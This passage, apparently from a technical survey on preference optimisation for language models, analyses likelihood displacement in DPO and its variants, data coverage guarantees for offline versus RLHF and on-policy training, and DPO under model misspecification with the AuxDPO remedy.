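
Several methods push the chosen response up more strongly than they push the rejected one down. If these pushes have strengths $c_w$ and $c_l$ respectively, the chosen response loses probability only when the overlap exceeds $c_w/c_l$. DPO's strengths are equal, so its threshold is 1. In the table, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s = \sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ is DPO's gradient weight.

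| Method | Loss on a pair | Overlap above which the chosen response falls |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a likelihood term | $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | $1 + \lambda/(\beta s)$ |
| DPOP | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta - \lambda\max(0, -\ell_w)]\big)$ | $1+\lambda$ while $\ell_w < 0$, otherwise 1 |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w - \kappa\beta\ell_l)$, with $0 < \kappa < 1$ | $1/\kappa$ |
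| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(h_\theta) + \big(\ell_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2 + \big(\ell_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | 1 at the start, higher once both responses fall |

The likelihood term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the threshold starts at 2 and rises to about 5 when the margin reaches 2, because the weight on DPO's gradient shrinks while the weight on the supervised gradient stays constant. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

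DPOP (Pal et al., 2024) adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its reference value. In the earlier worked example, $\ell_w = -2$ and $h_\theta = 8$. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty subtracts 10 from $h_\theta$, which changes the margin from 0.8 to −0.2. The loss then treats the pair as misordered until the chosen response regains enough probability.

DPO-Shift, from 2025, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by $\kappa < 1$. An equal fall in both log-probabilities then increases the loss, whereas it leaves DPO's loss unchanged. The drawbacks are that the prompt's constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels and that separating the two responses reduces the loss by less. The uniform-weight control in the GAW-PO experiments used the same loss with $\kappa = 0.489$ and stayed stable at a $\beta$ where plain DPO collapsed.

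Cal-DPO (2024) sets a separate target for each log-ratio, $1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen response and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are 5 and −5, so training would raise the probability of both responses, including the rejected one, whose log-ratio is −10. Fixing absolute levels may also hurt performance, since Cal-DPO was one of the pointwise methods that scored below DPO on Arena-Hard in the equally tuned comparison.

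All these thresholds apply to one pair in isolation. Updates from other pairs can still lower a chosen response's probability, and raising that probability does not determine which other responses become less likely.

### Removing the pairs that cause it

Razin and colleagues also tried filtering the data instead of changing the loss. They normalised the CHES score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates more than adding the likelihood term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

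Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal generally had lower CHES scores than pairs where both responses refused or both complied. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit in this task by dropping the latter pairs. CHES would be more useful where no label like refusal or compliance exists. Running DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models also avoided displacement.

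### A nonconvex divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the KL penalty in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that narrower penalty, the optimal policy cuts a response in the dataset to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

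The factor $1/e$ is where the KL's generating function, $t \log t$, has its minimum. For other f-divergences, the factor is the minimum of their own function, so Pipano and colleagues require the minimum to be at 1 or above. They also show that $f$ need not be convex, as f-DPO had assumed. Their choice is $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, and the resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log u_w}{u_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log u_l}{u_l}\right), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

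A tenfold fall in the chosen response's probability lowers its implicit reward by $23\beta$, compared with $2.3\beta$ in DPO. Displacement can still increase the margin, though. If the chosen response's probability falls tenfold and the rejected one's falls a hundredfold, the margin is about $437\beta$. Pipano and colleagues therefore describe their condition as necessary but not shown to be sufficient.

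Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four passes over the data, and GPT-4 judged each resulting policy against the model before training.

| Passes | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

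SquaredPO's stability is partly due to how its margin is scaled. Both methods used $\beta = 0.01$, a setting chosen for DPO. At that value, a hundredfold fall in the rejected response's probability gives SquaredPO a margin of 4.6, after which the pair has little further effect on training. DPO needs a log-ratio difference of 460 to reach the same margin. SquaredPO is therefore far more strongly regularised, and its win rate never rose clearly above 50%. DPO might have been as stable with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop.

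### Sharpness-aware training

Luo and colleagues address the squeezing effect by changing the optimiser to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours solutions where the loss is flat.

They analyse the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label, separated into directions by the curvature $\lambda$ of the loss with respect to the logits. One step multiplies each component by approximately

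$$1 - \eta\mu\big(\lambda + \tilde\rho\,\lambda^2\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled $\rho$. Pushing a response down corresponds to a negative learning rate $\eta$, so the components grow, and they grow fastest where the curvature is high. A negative $\tilde\rho$ slows this. With $\eta\mu = -0.1$ and $\tilde\rho = -1$, growth in a direction with curvature 0.5 drops from 5% per step to 2.5%, while in a direction with curvature 0.1 it hardly changes. SAM applied to the DPO loss has the required sign for both responses, because increasing that loss means making the rejected response more likely.

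Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which adds almost no computation. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the decline in the probability of rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. They report consistent improvements over DPO with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. Because the theory holds the features fixed, it does not cover the changes in hidden embeddings that explain the one-token results.

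### What a likelihood term leaves unprotected

A model can lose other abilities even when the chosen responses stay likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with a likelihood term ($\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.5$). Most pairs favoured long, detailed analyses over vague, shortened ones, and 171 favoured the correct software tool over a wrong one. Yuan fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

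The likelihood term kept the chosen responses from losing much probability. Their average log-ratio per token ended within about 0.05 of zero, while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. The drop in the rejected responses' probability therefore accounted for at least 96% of the margin.

Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. The last column gives the average change in the log-probability per token of the correct answers.

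| Task | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call in JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Extraction passed a test for equivalence within five points, tool calls narrowly failed it, and sorting fell by 30 points. The model had learned the category labels during supervised fine-tuning, but the preference data contained none. Midway through training, it gave invalid answers to about 20% of sorting questions, often inventing labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, invalid answers had dropped to 11%, while valid but wrong labels had risen to 26%.

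The likelihood term raises the probability of only the responses it is applied to, and it was not applied to the correct answers in these tests. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because a one-label answer is so unlike the long analyses preferred in the data. Three tasks are too few to establish this, especially since extraction also had no preference data and its performance held up. However, extraction shared companies and filing sections with the training pairs, which may have helped.

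A fall in the probability of correct answers also poorly predicts how much accuracy drops. The log-probability fell 1.4 times as much for sorting as for tool calls, but accuracy fell more than eight times as much. A tool call has a rigid structure that leaves few plausible alternatives at most positions, whereas a wrong category label is as easy to write as the right one.

Yuan did not train a version without the likelihood term, so the experiment cannot show how much damage the term prevented or whether it caused any. Yuan also adapted only 0.03% of the model's parameters, and full fine-tuning could give different results.

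## What a fixed dataset can guarantee

Likelihood displacement can move probability to responses that no judge has compared. The harm this does depends on how well the data cover the responses the trained policy might generate. Coverage also limits what we can prove about an offline method. The theorems below assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and, unless stated otherwise, that the reference model generated both responses in every pair.

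### Coverage of one policy, nearby policies and all policies

The ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more often a policy would write a response than the data contain it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, average this ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

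The coefficient is 1 for the reference model. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.8 for the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ and 10 for a policy that always writes the rarest response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest ratio instead of the average and bounds it for whole groups of policies.

| Type of coverage | Policies whose ratios must be small | What the data must contain |
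|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | One comparator, such as a good policy that a developer hopes to match | The responses that this policy would write |
| Local | Every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model | The responses that any such policy might favour |
| Global | Every policy that training could produce | Every response that any policy might favour, including terrible ones |

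Global coverage is unrealistic for long text. If some policy in the class always writes one particular 300-token response, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.5, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is about $10^{90}$. Single-policy coverage is more realistic, but only for comparators close to the reference model. A comparator that raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 on average has a ratio of about 20 on a 300-token response, and one that raises it by 0.1 has a ratio of about $10^{13}$.

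These probability ratios do not account for how a network generalises between similar responses. *Beyond RLHF* therefore compares errors instead. Its coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which a learned reward's squared error is at most $C$ times as large on the target policy's responses as on the dataset's. This coefficient can be finite even when the probability ratios are infinite, but a developer cannot calculate it from a dataset because it depends on the unknown target policy.

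### A response missing from the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The data contain a single comparison, in which A is preferred to B. If the policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest when $b = 0$, for any $a > 0$. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, even though its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because no reward can raise a reference probability of zero.

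The problem does not depend on the example's unanimous labels or on its reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. Suppose C has a reference probability of 1%, judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal log-ratio difference between A and B is then 10.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 |
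| Policy 1 | 99% | almost 0 | 1% | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Policy 2 | 10% | almost 0 | 90% | 0.58 | 3.9 |

The two policies have the same loss because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. $\beta$ sets that ratio but does not affect the total probability of A and B. The KL divergence does depend on that total, because it is measured over the policy's own responses, and 90% of Policy 2's are C. DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty on everything the policy generates, but the loss applies it only to comparisons between recorded responses.

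In RLHF the penalty would be 0.07 for Policy 1 and 0.39 for Policy 2. RLHF would therefore favour Policy 2 only if the reward model scored C at least 0.36 higher than A.

A reward model with no data on C could make that mistake too. Xu and colleagues prove that RLHF's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's, but the proof relies on the reference model assigning a response zero probability. If the reference model and the DPO policy both assign every response a positive probability, the DPO policy is also the RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the data equally well. In that case, RLHF's protection must come from limits on the reward model's scores and from a KL penalty computed on the policy's own text during training.

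Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated unseen responses, but PPO with its KL penalty still learned the optimal policy.

Moving probability to unseen responses can also be right. Song and colleagues describe three equally likely responses by two features, with values $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features. If the data compare only the first two responses, 73% of judges prefer the second, and $\beta = 1$, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both recorded responses lose probability to the third, which is the best if the true reward is also linear in the features.

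### What offline training and RLHF each require

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that DPO's implicit reward, once the prompt's constant is added, matches it on the reference model's responses with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. This assumption is generous, since comparisons cannot determine the constant. It also replaces the assumption that the policy class contains the optimal policy, without which a small $\varepsilon$ may be unattainable.

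Even this accuracy does not help if the reference model gives some responses zero probability. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on every response the reference model can generate. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of these has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The missing 10% goes to responses with zero reference probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same error moves 63% of the probability. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

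If global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The theorem for RLHF requires the same accuracy and a reward model whose scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The RLHF optimum then has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy, so the theorem needs coverage only for policies within that limit, and the local constant replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$.

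The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it may still be enormous. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. A policy within that limit could always give the same response, even one that has a probability of only two in a billion under the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a KL constraint permits exponentially large ratios, and they conjecture that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF.

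The separation also depends on bounding the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward. The stated justification is that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while DPO has no such step.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO. It estimates this penalty by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging their log-ratios, which requires no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 30.7%. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. HyPO is less simple than DPO because it has to generate text throughout training.

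*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses unlabelled samples to control the KL divergence. It proves a similar guarantee for a policy that meets an exact KL limit, given local coverage and accurate reward differences on the reference model's responses. The paper stresses that the KL limit does not itself provide coverage.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

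Let $\Delta(y)$ be the error of a learned reward on response $y$. The data keep this error small on the reference model's responses, but a policy's performance depends on the error on its own. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}.$$

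The coverage coefficient therefore limits how much the error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, $D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2]$, so penalising this divergence limits the error directly.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. The policy in the background section that wrote gibberish half the time had a KL divergence of only 6.2 but a coverage coefficient of about 250,000.

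### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, both with coefficient $\beta$. They keep the KL term because, as the f-DPO conditions showed, DPO's substitution fails without it. With $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the combined penalty is the f-divergence with $f(u) = \tfrac12(u-1)^2 + u\log u$. Its derivative is

$$\phi(u) = u + \log u.$$

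As in f-DPO, this derivative takes the place of the log-ratio in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(u_w) - \beta\phi(u_l)\big]\Big),$$

where clipping holds the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$, and the true rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Apart from the clipping, the only change to DPO is the extra $u$ beside the logarithm. Its effect appears in how much the implicit reward changes, in units of $\beta$, when a response's probability changes.

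| Change in probability | DPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls a hundredfold | −4.6 | −5.6 |
| Falls tenfold | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| Doubles | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Rises tenfold | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 4.6 | 103.6 |

The two methods treat decreases in a response's probability similarly, but a large increase requires a much larger reward gap under the new loss. Up to constant factors, its optimal policy makes no response more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference model, whereas the limit under a KL penalty is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

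### The single-policy guarantee

The main theorem makes two assumptions beyond those already stated. The first is that the policy class contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty. The second is that, for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $V$. The theorem treats the class as a finite set of $|\Pi|$ policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training on $n$ pairs then gives a policy $\hat\pi$ whose expected reward $J$ satisfies, for every comparator $\pi$,

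$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\,C^{\pi} + \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}.$$

With the best $\beta$ for a given comparator, only the first term remains, up to a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and a comparator with ten times the coverage coefficient takes ten times as many. The reward range has a larger effect. Raising $R$ from 1 to 2 multiplies $e^{2R}$ by 7.4, so the same accuracy takes about 55 times as many pairs even if $V$ stays fixed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than the other, nearly all labels agree, so they carry little information about the size of the gap.

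The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, which the developer does not know. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ removes the need to know it, but the bound then grows with $C^\pi$ instead of its square root. The comparator can also be the reference model, whose coefficient is 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the model it started from.

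The bound does not depend on the coverage coefficient $\hat C$ of the trained policy $\hat\pi$. The proof shows that $\hat\pi$ is optimal for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty. If $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square reward error on the data, overestimation adds at most about $\sqrt{\hat C}\,\epsilon$, while the penalty subtracts about $\beta\hat C$. The difference is at most of order $\epsilon^2/\beta$, however large $\hat C$ is. The same argument fails for DPO because the KL penalty can be small even when $\hat C$ is very large.

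The limit $V$ matters as much as the new loss. In the example with A, B and C, the data still don't determine C's probability under chi-squared preference optimisation. But if $\beta = 0.1$ and $V = 2$, C's probability can be at most about 10%, whereas the same limit on DPO's implicit rewards would allow 99.8%.

At these settings, the clipped margin lets a chosen response become at most about 20 times as likely. This allows little change per token in long text, with an average rise in log-probability of only about 0.01 per token over 300 tokens. The guarantee thus concerns modest improvements on the reference model.

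### When the data support two reward functions

Huang and colleagues construct a case where DPO fails and their method does not. The table shows this case with ten pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. Only two reward functions are possible, and they differ in which rare response is good.

| Response | Reference | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
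| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and good | 5% | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| Poor | 40% | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 2% |

There is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the ten pairs. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may produce the wrong one. If it does, DPO's policy has an expected true reward of 0.03, far below the reference model's 0.30. Chi-squared preference optimisation fits the same wrong reward but still gets 0.36, because it does not raise a rare response's probability as far.

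DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, so poor coverage is another possible cause of likelihood displacement. Raising $\beta$ is not a general fix. In a more elaborate version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that every value of $\beta$ either lets the policy follow the wrong reward too closely or keeps it too close to the reference model. Adding a likelihood term to DPO, which helps with displacement, also fails in this construction. Existing single-policy guarantees for that combination assume that the policy class is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in it, and language models do not satisfy this assumption.

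Noisy labels weaken the chi-squared guarantee without removing it. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) studies variants of the method, again assuming a finite policy class that contains the optimum. If a privacy mechanism flips each label with a known probability $q$, the bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2q)$, as it does for robust DPO. If an adversary controls a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels, the error gains a term proportional to $\alpha$ that more data cannot reduce. In earlier analyses this term was proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so for 4% corruption it falls from 0.2 to 0.04, ignoring constants.

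### Fixed data against fresh comparisons

*Beyond RLHF* proves an upper bound on the error of a method close to DPO that maximises the likelihood of the preferences without a reference model. The KL divergence from the target policy to the trained one is at most of order $C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $C$ is the paper's error-based coverage coefficient for the whole policy class $\Pi$. The theorem assumes that implicit rewards are bounded, that the policy class is finite and contains the target, and that preferences follow the target policy's probabilities.

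Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a corresponding lower bound. They study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalisation, and assume that the class contains the optimum. In the worst case, every method that learns only from $n$ pairs sampled from the reference model has a parameter error of at least order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how well policies within distance $R$ of the optimum cover its features and can grow exponentially with $R$. A better loss function therefore cannot remove the dependence on coverage. In the hard cases, the optimum is nearly uniform and the reference model strongly favours or avoids a few responses.

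On-policy DPO samples new pairs from the current policy in each round and has them labelled. For this, Kim and colleagues also assume correct Bradley–Terry labels, enough variation in the optimal policy's features, and a mild condition on how coverage changes with distance. The first round must still contain about $C$ pairs. After it, the policy is closer to the optimum and so generates more informative comparisons. With $\beta$ of order $1/R$, the number of pairs needed for a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

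$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to 1,000,000 and about 46,000. High precision still requires an amount of on-policy training proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but that amount is no longer multiplied by coverage.

Better-chosen data can also reduce the dependence on coverage. Kim and colleagues design a sampling distribution, fixed before training, that spreads comparisons across all feature directions. They draw half the pairs from this distribution and half from the current policy, which removes the coverage coefficient from the bound and takes only two rounds. Constructing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, which would be difficult for open-ended text.

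### When only the best response matters

The rates above concern recovery of a whole policy, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only the response that the learned reward ranks highest and measures how far its true reward falls short of the best available. For offline RLHF, the expected shortfall decreases as $e^{-cn}$, whereas earlier bounds on the KL-regularised objective decrease as $1/n$. For pairwise data, the implicit reward of an equivalent DPO policy ranks responses in the same order as the learned reward.

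Kang assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that the class is compact, and that every reward function in it separates the best response from all others by at least a fixed margin. The margin explains the fast rate, because once the reward errors are smaller than half the margin, the top response is correct and the shortfall is zero. The margin assumption is doubtful for text, since changing one comma in the best response usually produces another that is almost as good.

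Coverage also affects the constant $c$. If the reference model produces the best response once in a million samples, reward functions that are wrong only about that response fit the data almost as well as the true one. The rate is still exponential, but $c$ is so small that the bound becomes useful only for a very large dataset.

Kang's simulation does not test this case. It has six possible responses, and the reference model chooses each equally often, so no policy has a coverage coefficient above 6. With up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the shortfall, compared with 65.6% for a $1/n$ curve. The result also applies to choosing among responses by implicit reward, which differs from ordinary greedy decoding because a response with a high log-ratio can still be improbable.

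## When the model cannot represent the true reward

Even with full coverage and unlimited labels, DPO may not find the best policy a network can express. DPO's derivation assumes an unrestricted policy, but a real network can express only some log-ratios, and therefore only some implicit rewards. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO learns in that case.

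### A projection weighted by comparison counts

Suppose the data contain $n(x,y,y')$ comparisons of responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, with enough labels to reveal the true preference probability $p^*$. Up to a constant, the average DPO loss on such a pair is the KL divergence from the predicted preference probability to the true one. Minimising the total loss therefore selects the implicit reward

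$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the network can express. If this set contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the network has to get some pairs wrong, and the counts determine which ones.

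Training selects the reward whose predicted preferences best fit the data, but the resulting policy may not be the closest available to the optimal policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that minimising a preference loss may produce a different policy even if the network can closely approximate the optimal one. Ruling this out requires a further condition, roughly that the loss rises in proportion to the distance from the optimum.

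### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $t$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. Raising $t$ favours A and lowering it favours B, but C is always between them, so no value of $t$ can match the true reward order of B first, A second and C last.

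The published figures correspond to $\beta = 1$. Each comparison then calls for a different value of $t$.

| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap in implicit reward | Value of $t$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | $2t$ | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | $t$ | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | $-t$ | −2 |

DPO cannot fit all three pairs at once, so the sign of $t$ depends on how often each pair is compared. With 5 comparisons of A and B, 5 of B and C, and 50 of A and C, the last pair outweighs the others and $t$ is positive. With 10 comparisons of each pair, $t$ is negative.

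| Training | $t$ | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

Under the unequal counts, the best response loses probability, the second-best gains probability, and the mean reward falls below its starting value. This is worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, where the chosen response still gains on the rejected one. Here judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, but DPO makes A more than twice as likely as B. If each of the other pairs has five comparisons, DPO moves the wrong way once there are more than 18 comparisons of A and C.

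Missing data cannot explain this failure, because every response has a reference probability of one third and the calculation uses exact preference probabilities. IPO and DPOP, the DPO variant that penalises falls in the chosen response's probability, also move the wrong way under these counts, but only as far as $t = 0.10$, where the mean reward is 0.969.

However, the example depends on unequal counts, which the standard DPO pipeline would not produce here. If a uniform reference model generated both responses, each pair would appear about equally often, and DPO would improve the policy. More generally, when reward gaps are small, the logistic function is nearly straight and the projection becomes a weighted least-squares fit. If the reference model generates both responses in each pair, this fit gives the same policy update as RLHF with a large $\beta$. The danger is therefore greater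 for developers who reuse public datasets, where the mix of comparisons depends on how someone else collected them.

### Why RLHF moves the right way

Given the true reward, the RLHF objective contains no comparison counts. It averages reward over the policy's own responses, so what matters is how a change in $t$ affects that average. At the start, a small increase in $t$ moves probability from B to A, and the mean reward changes at the rate

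$$\tfrac13\big(1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) + 0 \times 0\big) = -\tfrac13.$$

The KL penalty is at its minimum there, so a small step in either direction barely increases it. Lowering $t$ therefore improves the objective for every positive $\beta$, whatever comparisons the dataset contains.

More generally, exact RLHF with the true reward can't lower the mean reward below the reference model's, even when the policy is very limited. The reference model is one of the available policies, and its KL penalty is zero. Because the penalty is never negative, any policy that scores at least as well on the objective must have at least as high a mean reward.

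This protection depends on the reward model. If the reward model can represent only multiples of the rewards (1, −1, 0), it is as restricted as the policy. It would then learn the same wrong reward from the unequal counts, and RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$, which training adjusts along with the policy:

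$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AuxDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)\big).$$

These variables account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Left unrestricted, they could fit all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing, so AuxDPO imposes the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

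with the gradient taken at the reference model's parameters. The left-hand side is the policy gradient that RLHF would compute at the start of training if $\delta$ were the reward. The constraint therefore allows only rewards that have no effect on RLHF's first step. In linear algebra, these rewards form the null space of the matrix of gradients, weighted by how often each response occurs.

In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at $t = 0$ are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires A and B to have the same $\delta$ and leaves C's free. The comparison of A with B then fixes $t$ at −0.5. Setting $\delta$ to 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C makes the other two comparisons fit exactly. Because all three comparisons fit, the counts do not affect the solution. Gopalan and colleagues report $t = -0.50$ and a mean reward of 1.20 under both sets of counts.

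### How far the linear analysis reaches

The theory replaces the implicit reward with a linear approximation around the reference model, and the RLHF objective with a quadratic one. Gopalan and colleagues prove that both approximation errors become arbitrarily small when $\beta$ is large enough, because the policy then stays close to the reference model. At the much smaller values that developers use, the policy can move far from the reference model.

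The approximation is already rough at $\beta = 1$. The exact RLHF optimum in the example is at about $t = -1.0$, with a mean reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves $t$ only half as far as it should. At $\beta = 10$, the exact optimum is about −0.053 and AuxDPO gives −0.05.

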